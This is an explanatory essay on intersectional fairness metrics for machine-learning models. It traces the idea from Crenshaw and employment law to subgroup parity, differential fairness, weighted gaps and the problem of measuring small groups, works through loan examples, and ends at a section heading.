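# Intersectional fairness metrics: the objections, and whether fairness requires more than measuring models

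## What intersectionality is and how it became a fairness metric

A fairness metric is a number that researchers compute from a model's decisions or errors to measure how equally the model treats different groups. Most fairness metrics compare groups by one attribute, such as women with men, or Black applicants with white ones. Intersectional fairness metrics compare intersectional subgroups, which are groups of people who share a combination of attributes, such as Black women over 50.

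The word "intersectional" comes from Black feminist politics and American employment law, and it reached computer science in the late 2010s. Computer scientists adopted one part of the idea, combining categories, and critics still argue about the part they left out.

### Origins in Black feminism and employment law

The *Combahee River Collective Statement*, which Barbara Smith, Beverly Smith and Demita Frazier (1977) wrote for a group of Black feminists in Boston, expresses the idea of intersectionality without using the term. The Collective held that racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression are "interlocking", and that a socialist revolution that was not also feminist and anti-racist would not guarantee Black women's liberation. The statement was a programme for political action and did not involve counting subgroups. Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Substantive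 Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, point to similar movements in Britain and continental Europe, and warn that crediting intersectionality to a single scholar erases the activists who came first.

That scholar is Kimberlé Crenshaw, the law professor who coined the term in 1989. One of her main examples was a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women brought against General Motors over its St. Louis assembly plant. According to the Eighth Circuit's 1977 appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, the plant had employed one Black woman before 1970, a janitor. Most of the other women made seats and upholstery, in a department with no Black women. The plant then hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 Black women held 155 of about 8,500 jobs, or 1.8%, in a metropolitan area where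 they made up nearly 22% of the population. A recession followed, and in January 1974 the company laid off the most recently hired workers first. Every Black woman at the plant lost her job except the janitor, who had worked there long enough to stay.

The United States District Court in eastern Missouri ruled against the five women in May 1976. The judge reasoned that General Motors' seniority rule could not be perpetuating past sex discrimination because the company had hired women for years, though those women were white. He told the plaintiffs to pursue their race claim by joining a separate suit against the company. He would not hear a claim on behalf of Black women, who could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". He also feared that new protected classes would multiply by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", a concern that statisticians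 later raised for different reasons.

The ruling was never settled law. The Eighth Circuit did "not subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning, though it upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent the rest back. Other courts held that Title VII, the employment section of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, does protect Black women, as Crenshaw acknowledges in a note to *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989).

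Crenshaw objected to the way of thinking behind such rulings, which she called a single-axis framework. If courts learn what sex discrimination is from white women's cases and what race discrimination is from Black men's, the law protects a Black woman only where her experience matches one or the other. She compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection, which can come from any direction, so an accident may involve cars from several directions at once. She argued that Black women sometimes suffer the discrimination white women suffer, sometimes the discrimination Black men suffer, often both together, and sometimes discrimination specifically as Black women. This last kind is why she wrote that the intersectional experience "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

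Another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, has had less attention from computer scientists and probably deserves more. The plaintiff alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. Because she had complained as a Black woman, the court would not let her represent women in general, and she had to prove her case with figures on Black women alone, of whom there were very few. Promoting two Black women to supervisor would have brought their number up to the expected level, and the court declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. So the law could fail Black women by refusing to consider them as a separate group, but also by considering only the figures for that group.

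Two years later, in *Mapping the Margins*, Crenshaw (1991) extended the idea to violence against women of color. She distinguished three kinds of intersectionality. Structural intersectionality is how a person's position at the meeting of race and gender changes what happens to her and how much help does for her. Political intersectionality is how feminist and antiracist movements each overlook her, and representational intersectionality is how popular culture portrays her. To illustrate the structural kind, Crenshaw described women's shelters in Los Angeles. Many of the women there faced poverty, child care duties and discrimination by employers and landlords as well as a violent partner, so a remedy designed for women without those burdens did less for them. She denied that she was offering a "totalizing theory of identity", and wanted others to add class, sexual orientation, age and color.

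### The statistics that fairness metrics compare

Crenshaw's evidence was partly statistical, but she didn't propose a metric. The metrics that computer scientists later applied to subgroups came from a separate literature on group fairness, and they measure whether some statistic of a model is equal across groups.

An invented example illustrates the main fairness metrics. A lender's model scores applicants by their estimated chance of repaying. It approves those who score 0.9 and refuses the rest, who all score 0.3. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. In Group A, 50 score 0.9 and 50 score 0.3, while in Group B, 20 score 0.9 and 80 score 0.3. In both groups, 90% of the high scorers and 30% of the low scorers would repay.

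| Statistic | What it measures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Approvals out of all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| False positive rate | Approvals out of those who would not repay | 5/40 = 12.5% | 2/58 = 3.4% |
| False negative rate | Refusals out of those who would repay | 15/60 = 25% | 24/42 = 57% |
| Accuracy | Correct decisions out of all decisions | 80/100 = 80% | 74/100 = 74% |
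| Calibration, at score 0.9 | Repayers out of those with that score | 45/50 = 90% | 18/20 = 90% |

Statistical parity requires equal selection rates across groups. The model doesn't meet this requirement, and both of its error rates also differ between groups. For example, a creditworthy person in group B is more than twice as likely to be turned away. Yet the model is perfectly calibrated, since a score means the same thing in every group.

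This clash made algorithmic fairness a research field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces the field to COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. (A "positive" here is a prediction of crime, so false positives harm defendants, whereas loan applicants are harmed by false negatives.) The tool's defenders replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements were true. Computer scientists then proved that when the base rate, the share of a group that has the trait being predicted, differs between two groups, no imperfect tool can have equal false positive and false negative rates across the groups and also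 make equally reliable predictions for both. Anyone who wants parity therefore has to choose what to equalise before asking which groups to compare.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) brought intersectionality into the testing of commercial AI, using a simple statistic, the share of faces a system got wrong. It tested three products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. Existing test sets were little use for intersectional testing. In one US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

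So they built their own dataset from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick skin type scale, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. They assigned gender from names, titles and appearance. The categories are therefore skin type and perceived gender, though later accounts often replace skin type with race. Darker women made up 21.3% of the set, about 270 people.

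| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first row might have thought Microsoft's product worked well enough for everyone. The error rate is 10.7% for women and 12.9% for people with darker skin. Both figures understate the error rate for darker-skinned women because they average it with the lower error rates of other groups.

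Portraits from the African parliaments tended to be of lower quality, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the photographs were good and skin types varied most. The pattern held, with all of Microsoft's errors falling on darker women, whose error rate was 23.8%. But the comparison group was tiny, since only 6.2% of the 437 South African members, or about 27 people, were lighter women. The researchers also did not conclude that skin itself was the cause, because darker skin might go along with face shape, or with conventions of dress and hair that the training data lacked. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) reports later work in which skin type was not the deciding factor.

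The numbers in the table are now out of date. The companies named in the study released new versions and substantially reduced their gaps, according to a 2019 follow-up audit summarised in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). When *Saving Face* (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, most results were still worst for darker and for female faces. Clarifai, the only one of the three that nobody had publicly audited on gender classification, had notably larger gaps on that task. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) retested the original portraits and found much higher accuracy for darker women, but the portraits were by then available to the companies, which may have trained on them. The table also leaves out transgender and non-binary people. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites tests in which commercial services did consistently worse on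 transgender people and could not classify non-binary people because they had no label for them.

Police use face recognition, a different task that matches a face to an identity, and its errors have also varied with the combination of race and gender. ID Tech Wire reports that in a 2019 test of 189 algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, African American women were more likely than other groups to be falsely matched when a system searched a database. Results from a British test of the tool that searches the UK's Police National Database became public in December 2025. The AI Incident Database, an archive of reported failures, reproduces the figures for the tool run at a lower setting than usual. The false positive identification rate, roughly the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match, was 0.04% for white subjects and 5.5%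 for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

The setting matters a great deal. ID Tech Wire describes an earlier test of a different system, used by London's Metropolitan Police, that found no statistically significant gap between groups at the force's own settings. For the national tool, the Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a second report in the AI Incident Database. But knowing about the gap had not been enough to close it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer suspects.

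### Fairness gerrymandering and subgroup parity

In Gender Shades, checking a single attribute would have revealed a problem, since every product did worse on women and on darker faces. But a model can also pass on each attribute and fail completely on the combination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a toy case in which a population is split evenly by race and by gender, the two attributes are independent, and a classifier accepts only Black men and white women.

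| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks only the table's margins finds a 50% acceptance rate for every group and approves the model. But inside the table, each combination of attributes is either entirely accepted or entirely rejected. Kearns and colleagues use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for cases like this, where a model passes a fairness test on each attribute alone but fails it on their combinations. It can happen without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they trained standard models on real data.

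The obvious remedy is to check combinations of attributes as well, but their number grows quickly. Three attributes with two values each make 8 subgroups, and ten make 1,024. The definition of a group also needs a limit. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model is "unfair" to the set of people it gets wrong. They therefore require parity only for subgroups that a reasonably simple rule over the protected attributes can pick out.

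The philosopher Youjin Kong states the resulting view most clearly, and criticizes it, in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022). According to Kong, most of the computer science literature considers an algorithm intersectionally fair if a chosen statistic is about equal across all the subgroups formed by combining protected attributes. Kong calls this view "PA", for parity and attributes; a plainer name is subgroup parity. For a loan model checked on gender, race and citizenship, with two categories each, it could mean that all eight subgroups have about the same chance of approval. With a different statistic, it could mean that creditworthy people in all eight have about the same risk of refusal.

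Subgroup parity has drawn statistical, technical and structural objections. Statistical critics doubt that anyone can measure it, because each added attribute divides the same data further, until a subgroup holds only a handful of people and its error rate is mostly chance. The plaintiff in *Moore* faced a similar problem. Technical critics would object even with unlimited data, because they think equal rates are the wrong goal when groups differ in underlying risk, or when the easiest way to equalise performance is to make it worse for someone. Structural critics such as Kong and Mirsch et al. think the attributes themselves are the problem, because a table of subgroups can show that Black women fare badly while leaving out the racism, sexism and institutional practice that Crenshaw and the Combahee River Collective were writing about.

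## The case for measuring fairness across subgroups

Fairness gerrymandering can be subtler than accepting only Black men and white women. The imaginary lender below is a milder example involving gender and age, where "older" means over 40.

| Subgroup | Share of applicants | Approval rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older men | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Younger women | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| Younger men | 10% | 40% | 60% |
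| Older women | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| Everyone | 100% | 46% | 54% |

The lender approves only 30% of older women, compared with 50% of older men. An auditor who checked gender alone would find approval rates of 48% for men and 43% for women. One who checked age alone would find 48% for older applicants and 44% for younger ones. Neither gap looks alarming, because so few older women apply that their low approval rate barely lowers the average for women or for older people.

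Something similar happens with real data. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) examined a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. Among those who passed, the model wrongly predicted failure for 0.6% of women and 1.7% of men, so a check on gender alone suggests that women fare better. But the rate was 3.9% for Black women and 1.5% for white men. A check on race alone would have shown a gap between non-white candidates, at 2.6%, and white candidates, at 1.0%, but it would have hidden the difference within the non-white group between Black men, at 6.5%, and Asian women, at 0.2%.

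Outsiders can compute these metrics, which matters when a company won't explain its model. In Kearns and colleagues' set-up, an auditor needs each person's protected attributes, the model's decision and, to compute error rates, the true outcome. The auditor doesn't need the model's other inputs, such as consumer data that a credit scorer has bought, or even need to know that they exist. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial products from the outside, and the companies then narrowed the gaps that the two researchers had found. Fairness between individuals is harder to check this way, because someone must first decide which applicants are alike enough to deserve the same treatment.

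### The four-fifths rule and worst-case ratios

American regulators were comparing selection rates decades before anyone proposed a subgroup metric. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with the highest group's rate. They generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, discussed in *Title VII and AI* (2023) how existing law on adverse impact may apply to AI hiring tools.

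The rule covers hiring, but the same calculation can be applied to loans. Women's approval rate is 0.90 of men's, and younger applicants' rate is 0.92 of older ones', so the lender passes when sex and age are checked separately. Older women's rate is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 of older men's, so the lender fails when the two are checked together. Defenders of subgroup metrics can therefore present them as a small extension of accepted practice.

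That precedent has become less secure. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination. The Trump administration also wants to drop a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of employers report the make-up of their workforce each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Comparing rates is still an established way to look for discrimination, but defenders can't assume that American regulators will keep doing it or collecting the data.

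Ghosh and colleagues turn the four-fifths comparison into a general recipe. The auditor picks a statistic, computes it for every subgroup, and divides the lowest value by the highest:

worst-case ratio = lowest subgroup value / highest subgroup value

A ratio of 1 means parity, and the lender's ratio is 0.6. The method works for selection rates, error rates, and positions in a ranked list. It is simple enough that an organisation that already monitors fairness can adopt it with few changes.

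But the result depends heavily on the choice of statistic. In the law school data, the ratio between Asian women's and Black men's rates of wrongly predicted failure is about 0.04, which looks severe. If the auditor instead counts correctly predicted passes, the same model's rates are 99.8% and 93.5%, a ratio of 0.94. Ratios between the rates of rare events can be extreme even when the rates differ by only six percentage points.

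### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, deal with part of this problem by comparing every possible outcome, including refusals. They also replace the fixed 80% threshold with a sliding scale. A model has differential fairness at level ε (epsilon) if, for every outcome and every pair of subgroups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | subgroup i) / P(outcome | subgroup j) ≤ e^ε

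In other words, ε is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two subgroups' rates, so it is 0 when all rates are equal. The lender's largest ratio is 50/30, or 1.67, for approvals and 70/50, or 1.4, for refusals. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.51 and 0.34, and the lender's ε is the larger, 0.51. A ratio exactly at the four-fifths threshold would give an ε of 0.22.

Counting rejections as well as acceptances can greatly increase the measured disparity. In one of Foulds and colleagues' examples, an employer hires everyone above a certain test score, and two groups have different average scores. The employer hires about 31% of one group and 93% of the other, a ratio of about three. But it rejects 69% of the first group and 7% of the other, a ratio of about ten, so ε is 2.34.

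Foulds and colleagues drew on intersectionality in choosing this definition, and they list five requirements for an intersectional metric. It should consider several attributes at once, protect every combination of their values, protect each attribute separately, protect small minorities, and correct differences that stem from structural oppression. The last requirement is why they want outcomes to be similar. A student's grades may reflect poverty, racism or untreated illness as well as ability, so a model that predicts grades accurately may repeat the effects of those disadvantages. Foulds and colleagues conclude that parity is usually desirable, assuming that people's underlying potential doesn't differ much between groups.

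Foulds and colleagues allow for exceptions. If applicants to a university choose departments with different admission rates, an auditor can compute ε within each department and report the highest value. They also offer a milder measure, which they call more politically conservative. It subtracts the ε of the original data from the ε of the model, so it counts only the inequality that the model adds. The two measures can give very different results. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) uses 1994 US census data in which 30% of white men but only 6% of Black women had high incomes. A model that reproduced those rates would have an ε of at least 1.61 but would add nothing to the inequality in the data.

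Protection for combinations of attributes also covers each attribute on its own. The approval rate for women is an average of the rates for older and younger women, weighted by their numbers, so it must fall between them. The lender's ε is 0.11 for gender and 0.09 for age, well below the 0.51 for the two together. With ten two-valued attributes, an auditor needs to check only the 1,024 full combinations to cover all 59,048 groups defined by one or more attributes.

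Differential fairness adapts the guarantee of differential privacy, a standard that limits what someone can learn about individuals from an algorithm's output. Suppose a neighbour knows the mix of loan applicants but nothing about one particular applicant, and the odds that this person is an older man rather than an older woman are nine to one. The odds fall to about 6.4 to one if the neighbour learns that the lender refused the loan, and rise to 15 to one if the lender approved it. No outcome can shift the odds between any two subgroups by more than a factor of e^ε, which is 1.67 here. Foulds and colleagues value this limit because someone who can infer race or gender from a decision could use that knowledge to discriminate later. The same factor limits how much more one subgroup can expect to benefit than another, whatever value people place on each outcome.

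Morina and colleagues apply the same formula to false positive rates and to true positive rates, which for a lender are the approval rates among people who would repay. A model meets their version of equalised odds if both sets of ratios stay within the limits. The loan table has no repayment data, so we can't tell from it whether the lender would pass.

Developers can also train models to reduce ε, though the results are mixed. On the census data, Foulds and colleagues' strictest model had an accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 83.9% for an ordinary one, and was noticeably worse at identifying high earners. The largest ratio between subgroups fell from about 5.2 to 1.5 for predicted probabilities, but only from about 8.3 to 5.0 for the final yes-or-no decisions, which are what people would actually receive.

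*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) builds eight metrics from the four-fifths ratio. The metrics differ in whether they compare whole groups or only people with similar qualifications, and in whether they use all predictions or only those for people who truly qualify. Stakeholders give a weight to each metric and to accuracy, and the training procedure looks for a compromise. A judge, a hospital or an advocacy group can therefore negotiate over the choice of metric.

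### Weighting gaps by group size

In differential fairness, a subgroup of five people counts as much as a subgroup of five million. Kearns and colleagues' metric gives more weight to larger groups. It requires that, for every subgroup G,

(share of people in G) × |overall approval rate − approval rate in G| ≤ γ

where γ (gamma) is the largest violation that the auditor will tolerate.

| Subgroup | Distance from overall rate | Share | Weighted gap |
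|---|---|---|---|
| Older men | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.018 |
| Younger women | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Younger men | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Older women | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.008 |

The weighted gap means that for every 100 applicants, older men receive 1.8 more approvals than they would at the overall rate, and older women receive 0.8 fewer. The lender passes if γ is 0.02. If γ is 0.01, it fails because of the advantage for older men; the weighted gap for older women is still within the limit. Kearns and colleagues define a matching metric for false positives. It uses only people whose true outcome is negative and weights each gap by the share of all people who are both in the subgroup and truly negative.

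Kearns and colleagues had two technical reasons for weighting each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. One is generalisation, meaning whether a result from a sample will hold in the whole population. In a sample of 1,000 applicants from the lender, the approval rate has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of about 2.4 percentage points for the 450 older men and 6.5 points for the 50 older women. Multiplying by each group's share reduces these errors to about 1.1 and 0.3 points, so the weighted gap can be estimated precisely even for small groups whose approval rates are uncertain. Kearns and colleagues prove that a large enough sample gives accurate weighted gaps for every subgroup at once, even if there are infinitely many, provided that the rules defining the subgroups aren't too complicated.

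The other reason is that weighting lets an auditor treat the search for unfair subgroups as an ordinary prediction problem. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants. If a subgroup has a weighted gap of γ, then membership in it predicts the model's decisions with an accuracy of at least 50% plus γ. The subgroup's size matters because a rule that picks out 5% of applicants can improve the guesses for only those 5%. The reverse also holds, with some loss. Anyone who can predict the decisions from protected attributes better than chance has found an unfair subgroup. So an auditor can train a second model to guess the first model's decisions from race, gender and age alone, and see whom it picks out.

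Kearns and colleagues also use the equivalence to show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can solve every case of this search, even for subgroups as simple as "Black and female and over 50". In practice they used regression methods that usually work well but come with no guarantees. They set up training as a game in which a learner proposes a model, an auditor looks for the subgroup with the worst weighted gap, and the learner adjusts the model. On a data set about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, the game produced models that roughly equalised false positive rates across subgroups and still made useful predictions.

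Foulds and colleagues object that weighting discounts the minorities that intersectionality is supposed to protect. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) extend this objection in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*.

### Exact searches for the most unequal subgroup

Recent work has improved the search for disparities across subgroups. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of people, such as a lender's approved and refused applicants. It calculates each subgroup's share of both sets and reports the largest difference between the two shares. Older women make up 3.3% of the lender's approvals and 6.5% of its refusals, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. The largest difference is for older men, who make up 48.9% of approvals and 41.7% of refusals, so the lender's maximum subgroup discrepancy is 7.2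 points, or 0.072.

The main attraction of this measure is that it needs much less data than older ways of measuring the distance between two populations, many of which need a sample that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Němeček and colleagues prove a bound on the sample size needed for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. With ten two-valued attributes, an auditor needs about 78,000 people from each of the two populations. With 20, the auditor needs about 142,000, even though the number of full combinations rises from about a thousand to about a million. The bound is cautious, so smaller samples may often be enough, but even these sample sizes are evidence against the idea that the number of subgroups alone makes an audit impossible.

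Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) prove in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that a subgroup's discrepancy, the new metric, equals its weighted gap divided by the product of the overall approval and refusal rates. For older men, that is 0.018/(0.46 × 0.54), or 0.072 again. The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so the same subgroup always has the largest value on both metrics. For this lender, that is the most favoured subgroup, so an auditor looking for the one that fares worst would also have to look at the individual rates.

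They find the subgroup with mixed-integer optimisation, a general method for problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The solver selects the attribute values that define the subgroup. Unlike a heuristic search, it can prove that no other subgroup in the data has a larger gap, without having to list them all. The worst case can still take exponential time, but solvers have become much faster.

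The same method can train a model. The solver produces a model, finds the subgroup with the largest gap and, if that gap is too large, adds a constraint for that subgroup and produces a new model. Fewer than ten constraints are often enough. The researchers left out ratio metrics such as differential fairness because they could not express them in the linear form their method needs.

### Calibration and probable fairness

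Multicalibration extends calibration from a few broad groups to every subgroup on the auditor's list. Among older women given an 80% chance of repaying a loan, for example, about 80% should repay, just as for everyone else. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that for any collection of large subgroups, there is a model that comes close to this standard and is only slightly more complex than the rules defining the subgroups. A calibrated lender can still approve subgroups at different rates, so Foulds and colleagues consider multicalibration weaker from a civil rights perspective. They accept it where the harm comes from wrong predictions, as in face analysis.

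Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, go back to ratios, but limit how often a large one may occur. Laws often prohibit discrimination on 10 to 20 attributes, and Molina and Loiseau doubt that it makes sense to guarantee fairness for every combination regardless of how many people it affects. In their definition, the auditor picks a decision at random, in proportion to how common it is, and then picks two people who received it. The auditor compares their subgroups' rates for that decision and takes the logarithm of the ratio, ignoring its sign. A model is "(ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair" if the result exceeds ε with a probability of at most δ (delta):

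P(|log ratio| > ε) ≤ δ

If the auditor sets ε at the four-fifths level, about 8.7% of random comparisons for the imaginary lender exceed it, so the lender passes if δ is 10% and fails if δ is 5%. As δ shrinks towards zero, the standard becomes as strict as differential fairness.

Molina and Loiseau also asked when an auditor could work out the gap between subgroups from the gaps on single attributes, which are much easier to measure. They proved that the combined gap is at most the sum of the single ones if the attributes are statistically independent, both among all applicants and among those who receive the same decision. The lender's applicants don't meet this condition, since most of the older ones are men and most of the younger ones are women. The lender's gaps for gender and age add up to about 0.2, but its combined gap is 0.51. Real data almost never meet the condition, so Molina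 and Loiseau derived looser limits that allow for dependence between attributes. They also got better approximations by treating closely related attributes as one.

They also offer a simpler reading of δ, which compares each subgroup with the whole population instead of with other subgroups. On that reading, δ limits the expected share of people who face a gap larger than ε. Older women are the only applicants whose rates differ from the lender's overall rates by more than the four-fifths level, and they make up 5% of all applicants, so the lender would pass if δ were set at 5%.

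## The objection that small groups cannot be measured reliably

Kearns and colleagues weight gaps by group size, and Molina and Loiseau tolerate gaps that affect few people. Both choices make an audit easier, partly because the auditor has to establish less about small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the intersectionality problem. A model has to be fair for every combination of attributes, and someone has to verify that it is, but many combinations contain too few people for the data to show how the model treats them.

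With n two-valued attributes, there are 2^n subgroups, and most real attributes have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups using a modest European list of protected characteristics. If a test set of 10,000 people were spread evenly across them, each subgroup would have fewer than four people. Real populations are much less even, so a few subgroups would have hundreds of people and many would have none.

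The smallest possible group has one member, and a model's measured accuracy for that group is always 0 or 1, however good the model is. Slightly larger groups have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for everyone, and an auditor tests it on 2,592 subgroups of four people each. Chance alone would produce roughly these results:

| Correct predictions | Measured accuracy | Number of subgroups |
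|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 1,062 |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 1,062 |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 398 |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 66 |
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 4 |

An auditor who divided the lowest accuracy by the highest would get a ratio of zero, even for a model that treats everyone equally. With 100 people in each subgroup, most measured accuracies would fall between 72% and 88%, but the lowest would still probably be in the mid-60s because there are so many subgroups. Chance can also hide a real problem. If the model's true accuracy for one of the four-person groups were only 60%, it would still be right about at least three of the four people almost half the time.

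These figures are point estimates, meaning single measured values without a margin of error. The objection is strongest against metrics that compare point estimates directly, such as the worst-case ratio.

### Three requirements for a solution

More data would help, but a group that is small in the population will be small in most samples too. Himmelreich and colleagues therefore set three requirements for a solution. Minimal Justice requires that the standard of fairness be no lower for some groups, such as disadvantaged ones, than for others. Consistent Conceptualization requires that fairness mean the same thing for small intersectional groups as for large ones. Incentive Compatibility requires that a metric not reward a developer for having less data about a group.

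Kearns and colleagues' weighted gap does badly on Minimal Justice because a group's weighted gap can never exceed its share of the population. If the auditor tolerates a weighted gap of 0.02, a lender could refuse every member of any group that makes up less than 2% of applicants and still pass.

Himmelreich and colleagues also object that weighting a group's gap by its share of the data gives developers an incentive to collect less data on that group. In their example, a group has a gap of 0.7 and makes up 0.2 of the data, so its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. (The first version of the paper misprints this as .014.) If the developer collected more data on this group until its share reached 0.4, the weighted gap would double to 0.28, even though the model would treat the group exactly as before.

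Defenders of the metric could reply that the weight is a group's share of the population, which doesn't change when a developer collects more data. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) define it this way in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, as the probability that a member of the population belongs to the group. A lender who tested the model on extra older women would still weight their gap by 5%, their share of all applicants. The reply works if the auditor knows the population shares from a census or a complete file of applicants. An auditor who has only the test data has to estimate the shares from it, and then the incentive returns. In either case, the reply doesn't help the metric satisfy Minimal Justice, because a true population share discounts a small group just as much.

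The requirements also help to sort the other metrics. Multicalibration's guarantee covers only subgroups above a minimum size, so it excludes the smallest ones. Molina and Loiseau's probable fairness allows a share of comparisons to exceed the limit, and small groups can fall entirely within that share. Differential fairness and the worst-case ratio do hold every group to the same limit, but an auditor who applied them to raw rates would wrongly judge the perfectly equal model in the table above to be unfair. Foulds and colleagues reduce this problem with a Bayesian model of the counts, but as Ferrara and colleagues note, they still compare the result with a threshold instead of testing it.

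### The optimist's and pessimist's metrics

Himmelreich and colleagues sketch their own solution using simple hypothesis testing, in which the tester holds to a starting assumption until the data make it implausible. Their two metrics start from opposite assumptions. The optimist presumes that the model is accurate enough for a group until the data show otherwise. The pessimist presumes that it isn't. For a group of n people with measured accuracy a, at 95% confidence,

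optimist's bound = a + 1.645 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

pessimist's bound = a − 1.645 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

The square root is the standard error. A group passes if its bound is at least as high as the required accuracy. The optimist's bound is the highest accuracy that fits the data reasonably well, and the pessimist's is the lowest. With a required accuracy of 0.7, the results look like this:

| Group size | Measured accuracy | Optimist's bound | Pessimist's bound |
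|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 0.76 (pass) | 0.44 (fail) |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.63 (fail) | 0.57 (fail) |
| 25 | 80% | 0.93 (pass) | 0.67 (fail) |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.82 (pass) | 0.78 (pass) |

The optimist's metric violates Minimal Justice. At 60% accuracy, a group of 25 passes but a group of 1,000 fails. The smaller group would pass with only 14 correct predictions (56%), whereas the larger one needs 676 (67.6%). The metric also creates a bad incentive, because a developer whose model serves a group badly can pass by keeping the sample small.

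The pessimist's metric reverses both effects. It requires 21 correct predictions out of 25, or 84%, for the smaller group and 724 out of 1,000 for the larger. A developer who is confident that the model works has a reason to collect more data, because at a measured accuracy of 80%, a group of 25 fails but a group of 100 passes, with a lower bound of 0.73. However, the metric also rejects many good models. Even if a model classifies everyone in a group correctly, the group needs at least nine members before an exact test can rule out an accuracy below 70%. The four-person groups in the earlier example could therefore never pass, and a developer might respond by withdrawing a useful model from those people instead of improving it.

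Himmelreich and colleagues tested their proposal partly by experiment. They began with 20 datasets, kept 18, and drew subsamples to compare the metrics' results with more and less data. They tested Kearns and colleagues' metric separately. The formulas for their own two metrics already imply that, if measured accuracy stays about the same, a smaller sample raises the optimist's bound and lowers the pessimist's.

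But the formulas break down for the smallest groups. If the model classifies a group's only member correctly, a is 1, the standard error is zero and the pessimistic bound is also 1. The metric meant to assume the worst then gives the model a perfect score on the basis of one person. If the prediction is wrong, both bounds are 0, so even the optimistic metric gives the model the lowest possible score. This happens because the standard error formula treats a sample without any variation as if it left no uncertainty. Statisticians have better formulas for small samples. The Wilson interval, which contains the true accuracies that would make the observed result reasonably likely, gives a pessimistic bound of about 0.27 after one correct prediction. Ferrara and colleagues criticize Himmelreich and colleagues more generally for relying only on large-sample approximations and offering no alternative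 for small samples. The flaw is easy to repair, but the two metrics as they stand fail for the small groups that motivated them.

### Testing many groups at once

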